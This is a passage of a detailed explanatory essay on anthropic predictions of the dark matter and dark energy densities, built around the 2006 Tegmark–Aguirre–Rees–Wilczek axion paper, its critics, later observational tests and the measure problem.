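# Anthropic predictions of dark matter and dark energy: the 2006 paper by Tegmark, Aguirre, Rees and Wilczek

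## How physicists came to predict constants from the existence of observers, up to 2005

An anthropic prediction is a probability distribution for what observers should measure, given that observers arise only in some places. Physicists use such predictions for quantities that their theories contain but do not explain. One is the density of dark energy, which accelerates the expansion of the universe. Another is the density of dark matter, unseen material that helps galaxies form through its gravity and outweighs ordinary matter about five to one. Max Tegmark, Anthony Aguirre, Martin Rees and Frank Wilczek made an anthropic prediction for dark matter in *Dimensionless constants, cosmology and other dark matters*, submitted in 2005 and published in 2006. They drew on a 1987 argument about dark energy and on two decades of work on a hypothetical particle, the axion.

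The standard theories of particle physics and cosmology work extremely well, but they rely on 31 numbers that physicists have to measure rather than derive. Tegmark and colleagues count 26 that describe particles and forces and 5 that describe the universe at large. Many physicists have hoped to derive them all from a deeper law, but some numbers have no such derivation. Wilczek's *A Model of Anthropic Reasoning, Addressing the Dark to Ordinary Matter Coincidence* (2004) gives the example of the distance from the Earth to the Sun, which might have looked to Kepler like a basic question of physics. We now know that planets orbit at many different distances, which depend on the accidents of their formation, and that the Earth is special only because the people asking the question live on it. Any serious explanation of its distance from the Sun has to mention that life would have a hard time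 much closer in or further out.

### Prior times selection factor

The same logic applies to a constant of nature if the universe is much larger than the part we can see and the constant differs from region to region. In that case

observed distribution ∝ prior × selection factor.

The prior is the constant's distribution across regions, predicted from physics without considering observers. The selection factor weights each value by how many observers form in regions with that value. Since nobody knows how to count them, physicists count something they hope is proportional to the number of observers, such as galaxies or stars.

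Suppose a hypothetical constant can equal 1 or 10, and that a region of space forms 100 galaxies if the value is 1 but only one galaxy if it is 10. If a theory gives 10 per cent of regions the value 1, then a hundred regions hold 1,000 galaxies with the value 1 and 90 with the value 10, so 92 per cent of galaxies have the value 1. A physicist who measured a 1 and considered only the prior, meaning the share of regions with each value, would count the result as mild evidence against the theory, even though the theory predicts a 1 for most galaxies. If a rival theory gives only one region in 10,000 the value 1, then 10,000 regions hold 100 galaxies with the value 1 and 9,999 with the value 10. Someone who considered only that galaxies form more easily at 1 would wrongly think this theory predicts a 1.

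Tegmark and colleagues write that taking selection into account is "no more optional than the correct use of logic", and they call anthropic arguments that leave out the prior spurious.

### Weinberg's argument about dark energy

In the simplest account, dark energy is a cosmological constant, an energy of empty space whose density, ρΛ, stays the same as space expands. Crude estimates from particle physics put ρΛ some 120 orders of magnitude above the density of matter. The true value is so close to zero that Janssen (2026), in *A gentle introduction to the cosmological multiverse*, compares it to a dart landing 10⁻¹²⁰ centimetres from the centre of the board. Until the late 1990s, most physicists assumed that some unknown principle made it exactly zero. In *Anthropic bound on the cosmological constant* (1987), Steven Weinberg instead asked how large ρΛ could be without preventing galaxies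 from forming.

Galaxies grow from patches of the early universe that were slightly denser than average. Gravity pulls matter into these patches while the expansion of space thins out everything around them. Matter thins and dark energy does not, so dark energy eventually takes over, and from then on it drives matter apart too fast for new clumps to collapse. Clumps that have already collapsed survive. For a spherical patch whose density exceeds the mean density ρ̄ by a fraction δ, Weinberg found that collapse requires

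ρΛ ≤ (500/729) δ³ρ̄.

As long as matter dominates, δ grows in proportion to the size of the universe and ρ̄ is inversely proportional to the cube of that size, so δ³ρ̄ stays constant. It roughly equals the mean density of matter when δ reaches 1 and the patch is about to collapse. The condition therefore means that dark energy must not yet outweigh matter when the galaxy forms.

The upper bound on ρΛ is then roughly the density of matter when the earliest galaxies formed. Weinberg placed these galaxies at a redshift of about 4, according to *On likely values of the cosmological constant* (1999). Distances in the universe were then five times smaller than today and matter was 125 times denser, so the bound allows a ρΛ about a hundred times today's matter density. Weinberg called this quite large. He warned that if galaxy counts ruled out even values one or two orders of magnitude below the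 bound, anthropic reasoning would not explain why ρΛ is so small. The value astronomers later measured is about two orders of magnitude below the bound, at the low end of the range in Weinberg's warning.

Turning an upper bound on ρΛ into a prediction requires a prior probability distribution. Weinberg argued that almost any smooth distribution would look flat over the habitable range, because that range is tiny compared with the energy densities natural to particle physics and nothing in known physics singles out ρΛ = 0. In *Likely Values of the Cosmological Constant* (1998), Martel, Shapiro and Weinberg compare this to the temperature of Antarctic ice, whose distribution must vanish at absolute zero and at the melting point, but which no one would expect to do anything odd at zero Fahrenheit.

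With a flat prior, the predicted distribution of the dark energy density ρΛ among observers depends only on the selection factor. Martel and colleagues took the number of observers to be proportional to the fraction of matter that ends up in galaxies, and calculated that fraction for every positive ρΛ. The prediction therefore depends on typical galaxies rather than the earliest ones. Typical galaxies form later, so much less dark energy is enough to prevent them from forming. Very small values of ρΛ are also unlikely, because far more regions have larger values that still let galaxies form. The middle 90 per cent of observers should find a ρΛ between 0.02 and 3.7 times the average over all observers.

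With a Hubble constant of 70 kilometres per second per megaparsec, the ratio of dark energy to matter that would put our region at the median depends on what observers need. It is 6.1 if they need something the size of the bright part of a large galaxy, 12.1 if a globular cluster (a ball of stars about a hundred thousand times lighter) is enough, and 4.0 if they need a group of galaxies. The measured ratio is about 2.3.

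That apparent near miss makes the argument look somewhat more successful than it was. Astronomers infer the size of the early density fluctuations from the microwave background, and the result depends on how much dark energy they assume. When Martel and colleagues used the dark energy values that observations then favoured, the density in our region was 0.01 to 0.04 times the average in the large-galaxy case. By their own probability table, only 3 to 9 per cent of observers would measure a value that low. Wilczek (2013), in *Multiversality*, puts the chance at roughly 10 per cent. He also questions varying ρΛ alone, since larger initial fluctuations would let galaxies form despite more dark energy.

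Still, these authors were arguing for a small nonzero value when the evidence for one was equivocal, and in 1998 observations of distant supernovae showed that the expansion is accelerating. Martel and colleagues concede that this kind of success gives the explanation only limited support. A measured value more than two orders of magnitude below the average would have refuted it, but a likely value cannot by itself establish that other regions with other values exist.

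### How a constant could vary

*Solutions to the cosmological constant problems* (2000) calls the anthropic explanation of the cosmological constant incomplete without a particle model in which the constant can take different values and a theory of the early universe that gives the prior probabilities of those values.

Inflation, a burst of extremely rapid expansion in the early universe, is the leading candidate for the second part. It smooths out a tiny patch of space and stretches it beyond the range of any telescope. In most versions inflation is eternal, meaning that it ends in some places but never everywhere, so it produces infinitely many regions, each at least as large as the one we see. Infinite totals make it unclear how to compare numbers of observers. Quantum fluctuations during inflation also shift any field that is free to vary, as Alexander Vilenkin argued in *Anthropic predictions*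 (2004), so a "constant" that depends on such a field has different values in different places. String theory may allow more drastic variation, because it appears to have an enormous number of solutions with different constants. Space could pass from one solution to another when a bubble of the new kind forms inside the old.

None of this gave physicists a calculated prior for ρΛ. They still justified the flat prior by arguing that a smooth function is nearly constant over a small enough range. They could do better for dark matter, because the density of one candidate depended on a random number whose distribution they knew.

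### The axion and its starting angle

The idea of the axion came from a puzzle about the strong nuclear force, which binds quarks into protons and neutrons. The theory of this force contains an angle, θ, that could be anything from 0 to 2π. Unless θ is 0 or π, the strong force treats a process differently from its mirror image and from its time reversal, and the neutron has an electric dipole moment, a slight separation of positive and negative charge. Experiments have found no such moment, which limits θ to less than about one part in a billion, and other evidence excludes values near π. Physicists call the puzzle of why θ is so small the strong CP problem. Tegmark and colleagues point out that observer selection doesn't solve it, because a far larger θ would make no serious difference to life.

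Roberto Peccei and Helen Quinn proposed that θ is a field that can change over time and settles very close to zero, where its energy is lowest. Weinberg and Wilczek independently realised that such a field implies a new particle, the axion, which is extremely light and interacts very weakly.

How the field settles determines how much dark matter there is. In the very hot early universe the Peccei–Quinn symmetry holds and θ has no definite value. When the temperature drops to an energy scale F, the symmetry breaks and the field takes on some angle at random, the misalignment angle θ₀. At first every angle has practically the same energy, so the field stays put. Much later, when the universe has cooled to the energy scale of the strong force, the energy starts to depend on the angle, and the field rolls towards zero, overshoots and swings back and forth like a pendulum with very little friction.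 The energy of this swinging thins out with expansion exactly as the energy of slow, heavy particles does. It behaves as cold dark matter. Wilczek gives the resulting ratio of dark to ordinary matter, here called ζ, as approximately

ζ ≈ 12 × (F / 10¹² GeV) × sin²(θ₀/2),

where a GeV is roughly the energy in the mass of a proton. A larger F means a lighter axion, which starts to swing later and has less time to lose energy, so more dark matter remains.

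If no inflation followed the symmetry breaking, patches with independent angles would be tiny on today's sky, and the observable universe would contain an enormous number of them. The average of sin²(θ₀/2) over all angles is one half, which gives ζ ≈ 6 for F = 10¹² GeV, close to what astronomers measure. For F = 10¹⁶ GeV, near the energy at which the forces of particle physics may unify, the same formula gives ζ ≈ 60,000. The standard conclusion was therefore that F could not be much above 10¹² GeV, which was awkward for the many string theories in which F is naturally far higher.

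If inflation happens after the symmetry breaking, the angles no longer average out, because a single patch with a single angle grows larger than the observable universe. Other regions have other angles, and all angles are equally common. With F = 10¹⁶ GeV, a region gets our amount of dark matter if its angle is a little under one degree. The first papers on axion cosmology mentioned this possibility in 1983, but it looked contrived, since by Wilczek's formula only about 0.45 per cent of the volume would have so little dark matter.

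### Linde's and Wilczek's proposals

In *Inflation and Axion Cosmology*, a preprint from November 1987 that was published the next year, Andrei Linde argued that volume is the wrong thing to count. He began with the obvious objection that most potential observers should live where the axion field started out large, because people consist of ordinary matter and a region gets the same amount of it whatever its angle.

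Linde replied by comparing our region with one where the field started ten times larger. That region has a hundred times more dark matter for each proton, so matter comes to dominate over radiation 10,000 times earlier, and the initial fluctuations grow into galaxies earlier by the same factor. Galaxies keep roughly the density that the universe had when they formed, which is inversely proportional to the square of its age at that time, so they end up a hundred million times denser than ours. Linde thought it very plausible that nobody like us could live in such a galaxy. Very small angles avoid this problem but are rare, so observers would most likely find themselves somewhere in between.

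The factor of a hundred million follows from fairly simple physics, but the inference that such dense galaxies would contain no observers is a judgement that others did not share. *Axions and the anthropic principle*, an Oxford paper published in December 1988, reports no mechanism by which too much axion dark matter would keep matter from condensing into structures that might support life. Linde ends his paper by calling for a much more detailed study of how galaxies and stars form as the field varies.

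Wilczek made the idea quantitative in 2004. As a first approximation, he assumed that the number of observers is proportional to the density of ordinary matter in regions of the same age, which varies as 1/(1 + ζ). Half of all observers then find a ζ of 1 or less, and about 20 per cent find one between 2 and 10. The result is nearly the same whether F is 10¹³ or 10¹⁸ GeV, because when F is large, raising it further makes all small angles rarer but hardly changes how observers are distributed among them. By the same formula, roughly a quarter of observers would find a ζ at least as large as ours, which is about 5, so our value is unremarkable.

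Linde and Wilczek both started by counting ordinary matter, not places where anyone could live. Taken alone, Linde's count favours a lot of dark matter and Wilczek's favours little. Linde counted all the ordinary matter in a region, which does not depend on the angle. Wilczek counted it per unit of volume at a given age, and this is lower in regions with more dark matter because they have expanded more by then.

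Wilczek expected a proper treatment to sharpen the peak around values like ours. With too much dark matter, the gas clouds that cool and break up would be too small to make stars efficiently. With too little, radiation would smooth away the fluctuations in ordinary matter, and structure would grow slowly. He admitted that these effects were hard to survey with confidence and referred readers to a paper in preparation.

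Hellerman and Walcher examined galaxy formation in more detail in *Dark Matter and The Anthropic Principle* (2005). Holding the other cosmological parameters fixed, they found that structure fails to form before dark energy takes over if there is too little dark matter, and that galaxies comparable to the Milky Way cannot form if there is too much. But the permitted range was too wide to explain a small misalignment angle. Most regions in the large-F scenario have far more dark matter than ours, so the prediction depends heavily on how steeply the number of observers falls as dark matter increases, which the limits alone do not determine. Tegmark and colleagues set out to calculate this decline, and they describe much of their paper as an attempt to put Linde's scenario on firmer astrophysical ground.

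## The 2006 calculation and how its predictions have fared

Tegmark and colleagues list the 31 constants because a theory in which constants vary has to predict a joint probability distribution for all those that do. They attempt this for only three: the density of dark matter, the density of dark energy ρΛ, and Q, the size of the initial density fluctuations, which is about 2 parts in 100,000 in our region. Changing the mass of the proton or the strength of electromagnetism would change chemistry, and nobody knows what could live if it were different. The three quantities they chose don't affect chemistry and matter to life only through their effect on galaxies, stars and planets, so working out how they affect life is a problem in astrophysics.

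### The prior for dark matter

The paper measures dark matter by ξ, the mass of matter per photon, which is about 4 electronvolts in our region. Unlike mass per unit of volume, ξ stays fixed as space expands. It includes ordinary matter, but dark matter makes up most of it.

A region's ξ depends on its misalignment angle θ₀ as

ξ = ξ* sin²(θ₀/2),

where ξ* is the largest possible value. All angles between 0 and π are equally common, so the share of regions with less than a given ξ is

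P = (2/π) arcsin √(ξ/ξ*).

Differentiating gives the prior probability density:

f(ξ) = 1 / (π √(ξ(ξ* − ξ))).

When ξ is much smaller than ξ*, the bracket is nearly constant and f is proportional to ξ^(−1/2). This is because the dark matter density grows as the square of the angle when the angle is small. Half the angle gives a quarter of the density, so half as many regions fall below a quarter of a given density as fall below that density itself.

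The symmetry-breaking scale F affects only ξ*, which does not change the shape of the curve, so there is no free parameter to adjust. For the same reason, the prior does not depend on how ξ* varies with F, which is a point of disagreement. ξ* grows as F⁴ in the 2006 paper but in proportion to F in Wilczek's earlier formula.

With a probability density proportional to ξ^(−1/2), the probability that ξ lies between some value and twice that value grows as √ξ. The density is highest at small values, but large values span a much wider range. Most regions therefore have a ξ close to the maximum, and the selection factor has to explain why we see such a small value.

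### From halos to habitable planets

Tegmark, Aguirre, Rees and Wilczek count stable solar systems as a stand-in for observers. Such a system first requires a halo, a gravitationally bound clump of dark matter in which a galaxy can form.

Fluctuations hardly grow until matter outweighs radiation. A region with twice as much matter per photon reaches that point when it is twice as hot. It then has eight times as many photons in each unit of volume and twice as much matter for each photon, so its matter is 16 times denser. In general, the density at the crossover is proportional to ξ⁴. From then on, fluctuations grow in proportion to the size of the universe. A fluctuation of size Q has to grow by a factor of about 1/Q before it collapses, and in that time the expansion thins out matter by a factor of Q³. The first halos therefore have a characteristic density proportional to

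Q³ξ⁴.

This is where Linde's factor of a hundred million came from: it is a hundredfold increase in ξ, raised to the fourth power.

Next, the gas in the halo has to cool. It heats up as it falls in, and it stays a diffuse cloud unless it can radiate the heat away within roughly the age of the universe at the time. This rules out halos that are not dense enough.

Gas that cools settles into a rotating disc, which breaks up into stars only if the gas is dense enough compared with the dark matter around it. The paper's estimates of how much dark matter would prevent this range from about 12 to about 10,000 times the amount of ordinary matter, depending on the halo and on how cold the gas gets. The paper's summary uses a limit of roughly 100, which corresponds to a ξ about 20 times ours. The halo must also be massive enough to keep its gas when the first supernova explodes, because planets need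 the heavy elements that supernovae scatter.

Finally, Tegmark and his colleagues require that a typical planet go a billion years without a disruptive encounter with a passing star. A star that comes as close to the planet's sun as the Earth is to ours can throw the planet into a lethal orbit or out of the system. The danger rises with the density and speed of the stars, so this requirement rules out halos that are too dense. At our value of Q, it limits ξ to roughly five times our value.

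Comets could make the limit much stricter, because passing stars also disturb the cloud of comets around a solar system and send some inwards. But in a dense galaxy such encounters might soon strip most of the cloud away, so Tegmark and his colleagues could not say whether the risk would go up or down.

### The predicted amount of dark matter

Dark energy makes large values of ξ even more common among observers. Halos can form as long as ρΛ is not much larger than Q³ξ⁴, so a region with twice our ξ can form halos with up to 16 times as much dark energy. If all values of ρΛ in this range are equally likely, as Weinberg argued, then 16 times as many regions with that ξ will form halos. Counting the matter in all halos therefore gives a selection factor of ξ⁴, which predicts far more dark matter than we observe. Tegmark and his colleagues recognise that this would rule out their axion model.

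They avoid it by excluding dense halos. In their worked example, observers live only in halos whose density is less than 5,000 times the universe's average matter density today. A halo ends up about 180 times as dense as the universe was when the halo formed, so this limit excludes halos that formed before the universe reached about a third of its present size.

For small ξ, the cap makes no difference. The prior contributes ξ^(−1/2), the halos ξ⁴, and counting by logarithmic intervals another factor of ξ, so the probability rises as ξ^(9/2). For large ξ, most matter ends up in halos that are too dense, so only the matter that collapses late counts, and it can collapse late only where dark energy is weak. The selection factor then falls as ξ^(−4/3), and the probability as ξ^(−5/6).

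Tegmark, Aguirre, Rees and Wilczek report good agreement with the observed dark matter density. *Axions, Inflation and the Anthropic Principle* (Mack 2009) puts the peak of their probability curve at about 3 times the observed density, with a 95 per cent range from about two thirds of that density to 100 times it. The observed density is therefore near the bottom of a range that spans a factor of about 150. In 2013, Wilczek called the prediction "successful (though loose)" and the criteria for habitable structures crude.

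Halo density depends on the fourth power of ξ, so raising the cap tenfold moves the whole curve up by a factor of only 1.8. The exact value of the cap matters much less than which density it applies to.

Stellar encounters depend on the density of stars, which consist of ordinary matter. If the cap applies to ordinary matter rather than all matter, the decline at large ξ disappears, and the probability keeps rising as √ξ. A region with an enormous amount of dark matter can then still have habitable galaxies, if they form very late and have a low density of ordinary matter. Tegmark and his coauthors point out this failure and argue that it comes from omitted physics. Extra dark matter makes stars move faster, so encounters become more frequent, and it makes the gas hotter and harder to cool. They expect a full calculation to restore a curve much like the first one, but they do not carry it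 out, and they say the decline could be steeper or shallower.

This is the weakest step in the paper. The steep rise at small ξ follows from well-understood physics, but whether our value is typical depends on the decline at large ξ. If cooling and encounters turned out not to contribute to that decline, the rise would continue until the limit on star-forming discs ended it, and most observers would probably see several times more dark matter than we do.

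### Dark energy and the initial fluctuations

The same calculation also predicts the dark energy density, ρΛ. If Q and ξ have their measured values everywhere, the prediction reproduces the earlier results. Tegmark and colleagues call this "an unequivocal success", which is generous, since most observers would measure a larger ρΛ than we do.

If Q and ξ also vary, the scale of the prediction depends on the greatest density at which a halo is still habitable, and hence on the constants that govern atoms and stars, rather than on the measured values of Q and ξ. Whether the observed ρΛ fits the prediction then depends sensitively on how dangerous dense halos are, which is the least certain part of the calculation.

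The paper reverses an earlier conclusion about Q by letting ξ vary too. If ξ is fixed, the selection factor grows as Q³, so observers should find the largest Q that planets can survive, unless the prior falls at least as fast as Q^(−4). Cosmologists had wondered why our universe is so much smoother than that. If ξ also varies, the encounter limit depends on both quantities, because the density of ordinary matter is proportional to Q³ξ³ when the amount of ordinary matter per photon is fixed. Qξ is therefore constant along this limit, and the total halo density, Q³ξ⁴, is greatest where ξ is large and Q is small. By the paper's rough limits, the favoured Q moves from about five times ours to about a quarter of ours.

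This isn't a prediction of Q, because nobody had a reliable prior for it. It also creates a problem for the dark matter result, which assumes that Q is the same everywhere. In the favoured corner, ξ is about 20 times the value we observe.

### Is the argument circular?

Within weeks of the paper appearing, the mathematical physicist Peter Woit criticised it in a blog post, *Wilczek Goes Anthropic* (2005). He suspected that the reasoning was circular, because assuming that life could not exist in a very different universe puts facts about our own universe into the calculation, so it is no surprise when they come out again. He also doubted that the result revealed anything about axions, since quite different priors would seem to fit the observed density equally well.

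The second objection is correct, as the paper's exponents show. If the prior were proportional to ξⁿ, the probability would rise as ξ^(n+5) and then fall as ξ^(n−1/3), so it would have a peak for any n between −5 and 1/3. A flat prior (n = 0) gives a peak in roughly the same place as the axion prior. Finding that our ξ is fairly ordinary therefore does little to distinguish between these priors.

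The charge of circularity is only partly right. Tegmark and his coauthors assume that observers need planets around stars, as we do, but this is reasonable when chemistry is the same everywhere. They also don't assume that our amount of dark matter is the best one, and the version with a cap on ordinary matter shows that their method can give the wrong answer. But they don't derive the cap of 5,000 from their analysis of stellar encounters, and a reader can't tell how many other caps they would have found equally reasonable.

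Woit's broader complaint was that such arguments may not be falsifiable. Tegmark and colleagues reply that one observation can refute a theory that predicts only probabilities. For example, a vertically polarised photon passing through a filter set 89.9 degrees from vertical would count against quantum mechanics at 99.9997 per cent confidence, because the theory gives it about a three-in-a-million chance of getting through. They see the difficulty as calculating the probability distribution rather than being unable to visit other regions.

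Woit accepts that some multiverse theories can fail in this way, and thinks some already have. Protons live far longer than life requires, so a theory in which their lifetime varies widely, with nothing to favour long lifetimes, predicts that we should see them decay much faster. By this standard the dark matter prediction is testable but weak, because its range spans a factor of 150 and many other results would also have fit. Better evidence has to come from the axion scenario's other consequences.

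### Gravitational waves and axion fluctuations

In this scenario the axion field already exists during inflation, and quantum fluctuations shift its angle slightly from place to place. The angle in our region has to be small, so even a tiny shift changes the amount of dark matter by a noticeable fraction. This produces isocurvature fluctuations, in which the ratio of dark matter to radiation varies, whereas in ordinary fluctuations the two rise and fall together. The difference would show up in the microwave background, and by 2005 observations had limited isocurvature fluctuations to about 30 per cent of Q, or 9 per cent when measured by their power.

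Staying below this limit requires inflation to happen at a fairly low energy. For F = 10¹² GeV, the paper puts the maximum at about 10¹³ GeV. Inflation also produces gravitational waves, but they are detectable only if its energy was at least about 10¹⁶ GeV. Tegmark and his colleagues conclude that, if the simplest axion models are right, observations of the microwave background will find no gravitational waves from inflation.

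They add that the limit on the energy tightens as F increases, but this depends on their assumption that ξ* grows as F⁴. With the slower growth in Mack's formulas, the limit instead loosens somewhat as F increases, but it stays well below 10¹⁶ GeV, so the prediction holds.

The prediction seemed to have failed in March 2014, when the team behind BICEP2, a telescope at the South Pole, announced that it had detected gravitational waves from inflation, with a strength of about 0.2 relative to the ordinary density fluctuations. This would have put the energy scale of inflation at around 10¹⁶ GeV and ruled out the simplest version of the scenario. Early in 2015, a joint analysis with the Planck satellite team showed that dust in our own galaxy could account for the signal, so it was no longer good evidence of gravitational waves. In 2021 the successor experiments lowered the upper limit on the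 relative strength to 0.036, and by the end of 2025 nobody had confirmed a detection.

The prediction is therefore still consistent with observations, but so is every other theory in which inflation happens at low energy. The present limit still allows energies of about 10¹⁶ GeV, far above what the axion scenario permits, so the lack of a detection is much less informative than a detection would have been.

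Planck's 2018 analysis likewise found no isocurvature fluctuations and limited them to roughly 4 per cent of the total power. Wilczek had written that a detection would be very encouraging for the scenario. The lack of one only means that the energy of inflation must be lower still.

Mack considers this requirement a serious problem. If inflation happened at a high energy, the angle would have to be far smaller than is needed to avoid too much dark matter. Observer selection can't explain that, because isocurvature fluctuations slightly above the present limit wouldn't harm observers. Selection on dark matter helps only if the expansion rate during inflation was below about 10¹⁰ GeV (physicists express the rate as an energy), compared with about 10¹³ GeV for detectable gravitational waves. In simple models, such a low rate requires the energy of the field that drives inflation to change extremely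 slowly. The parameter Mack uses to measure this would have to be about 10⁻¹² or less for F = 10¹⁶ GeV, which is smaller than the unexplained factor of about 10⁻¹⁰ in the strong CP problem that the axion was supposed to solve.

How much this counts against the axion depends on how unlikely low-energy inflation is. Mack assumes that a small value of the parameter is correspondingly improbable, but nobody knows its distribution. Mack also points out that some models with two fields naturally give expansion rates as low as 10⁴ GeV, which would remove the isocurvature problem. The objection is much stronger against the axion combined with the simplest kind of inflation than against the axion itself.

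### WIMPs and searches for axions

The paper's other main claim concerns WIMPs, hypothetical heavy particles that interact through the weak force and were the favourite dark matter candidate in 2005. Habitability depends on the total amount of dark matter, and the axion prior favours more axions. If WIMPs exist and their density is nearly the same everywhere, the axion density should therefore tend to rise until the total becomes dangerous, which would leave comparable amounts of the two. Tegmark and his colleagues warned that if physicists discovered WIMPs, it would be premature to declare the problem of dark matter solved until someone had measured whether WIMPs accounted for all of it.

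That situation has not arisen, so the claim remains untested. The Large Hadron Collider had found no WIMPs by the end of 2025, and 2024 results from LUX-ZEPLIN, a very sensitive underground detector in South Dakota, showed no sign of them.

Axions with a large F are hard to find because they interact weakly. The established method, which uses a magnetic field to convert axions into microwaves, works best for F around 10¹² GeV. Wilczek pointed to magnetic resonance as a way to reach larger values. ABRACADABRA, a small MIT experiment using a different magnetic technique, published null results in 2019 and 2021, but was not yet sensitive enough to detect an axion that solves the strong CP problem.

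Black holes offer a test that doesn't require axions to be the dark matter. Arvanitaki and Dubovsky (2010), in *Exploring the String Axiverse with Precision Black Hole Physics*, studied axions whose wavelength is about as large as a spinning black hole. These axions build up in a cloud around the hole and take away its spin, so old black holes of the matching mass should not spin fast. Measured spins suggested that F is below about 2 × 10¹⁷ GeV. Arvanitaki and Dubovsky called this bound only indicative, because another analysis found a much slower spin for one key black hole, and a second may have been too young to have slowed down. Such clouds should also emit gravitational waves, but searches of LIGO, Virgo and KAGRA data from 2019 and 2020 found none from this source.

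### More than one axion

String theory may predict dozens of axions instead of one, which makes our small amount of dark matter harder to explain. If several of them are heavy, several angles have to be small by chance at the same time, instead of just one.

Arvanitaki and Dubovsky calculated how the chance of seeing no more dark matter than we do falls as the number of axions rises. They assumed that observers can exist only where the ratio of dark to ordinary matter, ζ, is between 2.5 and 100, limits they took from the 2006 paper. They weighted each region by 1/(1 + ζ), which follows from a particular rule for comparing infinite numbers of observers. The chance is then 0.3 with one axion, 0.16 with two, 0.06 with three and 0.02 with four. Without the weighting, it is 0.08, 0.03, 0.007 and 0.001. They also noted that even a single axion could be problematic if WIMPs make up much of the dark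 matter, because the axion's share, and so its angle, would have to be even smaller.

Baryakhtar, Cyncynates and Henry (2026), in *Axiverse Lampposts*, use the same weight and find two effects that make this decline less steep. If inflation lasts long enough at a low energy, the heavier axion fields settle near their lowest energy before it ends, which makes their angles small. Axions that interact with one another have a smaller range of motion than independent ones, so they produce less dark matter. Both effects reduce the number of axions whose angles have to be small by chance. They acknowledge that the weight depends on uncertain astrophysics and on the choice of counting rule, although the exponential decline for many independent axions does not depend on the particular weight.

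The axions that still need small angles should end up with comparable densities, much as the 2006 paper expected for axions and WIMPs. Each would then supply only part of the dark matter, making most of them harder to detect. Baryakhtar and colleagues find that the axion tied to the strong force is an exception. Mixing typically weakens an axion's interactions with ordinary matter, but not this one's, so it remains one of the best targets for a direct search.

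## Whether the prediction depends on how observers are counted

Arvanitaki and Dubovsky used a weight of 1/(1 + ζ), where ζ is the ratio of dark to ordinary matter. This weight comes from a rule for comparing infinite numbers of observers, not from how dark matter affects life, and physicists disagree on which rule to use.

### The measure problem

Eternal inflation produces infinitely many regions of every kind. The fraction of observers who see a given amount of dark matter is then infinity divided by infinity, which has no definite value until someone specifies the order of counting. Suppose infinitely many regions have little dark matter, infinitely many have a lot, and each region is listed exactly once. If the list alternates between the two kinds, half of its entries have little dark matter. If the same regions are reordered so that two with a lot follow each one with little, the fraction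 is a third.

A measure is a rule that settles the order of counting. Many measures count everything up to a cutoff, such as a particular time, and then keep moving the cutoff further out. An eternally inflating universe grows exponentially, so most of the regions that exist at any cutoff formed shortly before it, and a small change in the cutoff greatly changes which regions count. Relativity also provides no single clock for all of space, so one could stop counting when local clocks show a certain time or when space has stretched by a certain factor. These choices generally give different fractions, however late the cutoff.

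Tegmark and colleagues knew of this problem but argued, apparently correctly, that it doesn't affect their axion prior. The axion field holds practically no energy during inflation, so the misalignment angle doesn't affect how fast a region grows or how long it inflates. All angles therefore stay equally common under a cutoff based on time or volume.

Tegmark and colleagues also describe dark matter as a rare case in which there are no problems of principle in calculating either the prior or the selection factor. This is harder to defend, because their selection factor is proportional to the number density of solar systems, and a density requires a choice of volume. They start from a fixed volume at the end of inflation, which contains the same amount of ordinary matter whatever the axion angle, so in effect they count solar systems per unit of ordinary matter. Hellerman and Walcher had already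 objected to a similar step in Martel and colleagues' work on dark energy, because a number density of observers depends on how one slices spacetime into moments. Counting per unit of ordinary matter is reasonable, but axion physics does not require it.

### Two ways to count observers of dark matter

Freivogel (2008), in *Anthropic Explanation of the Dark Matter Abundance*, shows how much the way observers are counted matters. He fixes everything except the misalignment angle, which gives a prior proportional to ζ^(−1/2). As a crude approximation, he assumes that each unit of ordinary matter produces the same number of observers if ζ is between the 2006 paper's limits of 2.5 and 100, and none otherwise.

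If we count per unit of ordinary matter, the prior is the whole distribution between these limits. The integral of ζ^(−1/2) is 2√ζ, so the share of observers who see less dark matter than we do, with ζ = 5 in our region, is

(√5 − √2.5) / (√100 − √2.5) ≈ 0.08.

Freivogel prefers the causal diamond, a measure that Raphael Bousso proposed. It follows a single path through spacetime and counts only what lies within the path's horizon, meaning close enough to send a signal to the path. The motivation comes from black holes, where information that falls in seems to exist both inside and outside. Having two copies would contradict quantum mechanics, but no single observer can see both. Some physicists conclude that a theory should describe only what one observer could in principle see.

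This measure adds a factor of 1/(1 + ζ). When matter and dark energy have equal densities, the density of matter is ρΛ, which also sets the volume within the horizon. The total mass of matter inside is therefore the same for every ζ, and ordinary matter makes up a fraction 1/(1 + ζ) of it. As long as radiation is negligible, the expansion history measured from that moment doesn't depend on ζ either, so the same factor applies whenever observers are likely to exist. As in Wilczek's count per unit of volume, regions with more dark matter have expanded further, so their ordinary matter is more thinly spread.

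The distribution is now proportional to 1/(√ζ(1 + ζ)), whose integral is 2 arctan √ζ. The share becomes

(arctan √5 − arctan √2.5) / (arctan √100 − arctan √2.5) ≈ 0.31,

which Freivogel gives as 30 per cent. The same observation is somewhat unusual under one rule and ordinary under the other, with identical physics in every region.

The difference grows if observers can live with more dark matter. Hellerman and Walcher got an upper limit of about 10⁵ by asking when a galaxy could still collect as much ordinary matter as the Milky Way. With dark energy at its observed density, the largest structure that can form has a mass of about 10¹⁶ suns, and the Milky Way has about 10¹¹ suns' worth of ordinary matter, so dark matter can outweigh ordinary matter by a factor of about 10⁵. They note that observers might also evolve in much smaller galaxies, which would loosen the limit further. Neither paper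 works out the shares for an upper limit of 10⁵, but they follow from the two formulas above:

| Share of observers who see less dark matter than we do | ζ up to 100 | ζ up to 10⁵ |
|---|---|---|
| Counting per unit of ordinary matter | 8% | 0.2% |
| Causal diamond | 31% | 26% |

If we count observers per unit of ordinary matter, nearly all of them live close to whatever upper limit we assume for the amount of dark matter, because the prior favours large amounts. But with the extra factor, the probability for each doubling of ζ declines as 1/√ζ when ζ is large. The 2006 prediction was weakest at large ξ, where it relied on uncertain estimates of the dangers of dense galaxies. With the causal diamond, those estimates hardly affect the result.

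The lower limit matters more. If observers can exist down to ζ = 1, where radiation would start to smooth away the fluctuations that become galaxies, Freivogel finds that 53 per cent see less dark matter than we do, which wouldn't make our value unusual either. A more serious limitation is that he keeps dark energy fixed. In the 2006 calculation, letting dark energy vary made large amounts of dark matter much more common among observers, and Freivogel leaves varying both to future work.

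### Counting observations instead of observers

For dark energy, the choice of what to count can make an even larger difference. Starkman and Trotta, in *Why anthropic reasoning cannot predict Lambda* (2006), weight each region by the largest number of observations its inhabitants could ever make. They assume civilisations are so rare that each can collect all the energy within its reach without competition. The minimum energy needed for an observation is proportional to the temperature of the surroundings, so a civilisation can make the most observations by saving its energy until space is as cold as it will ever get.

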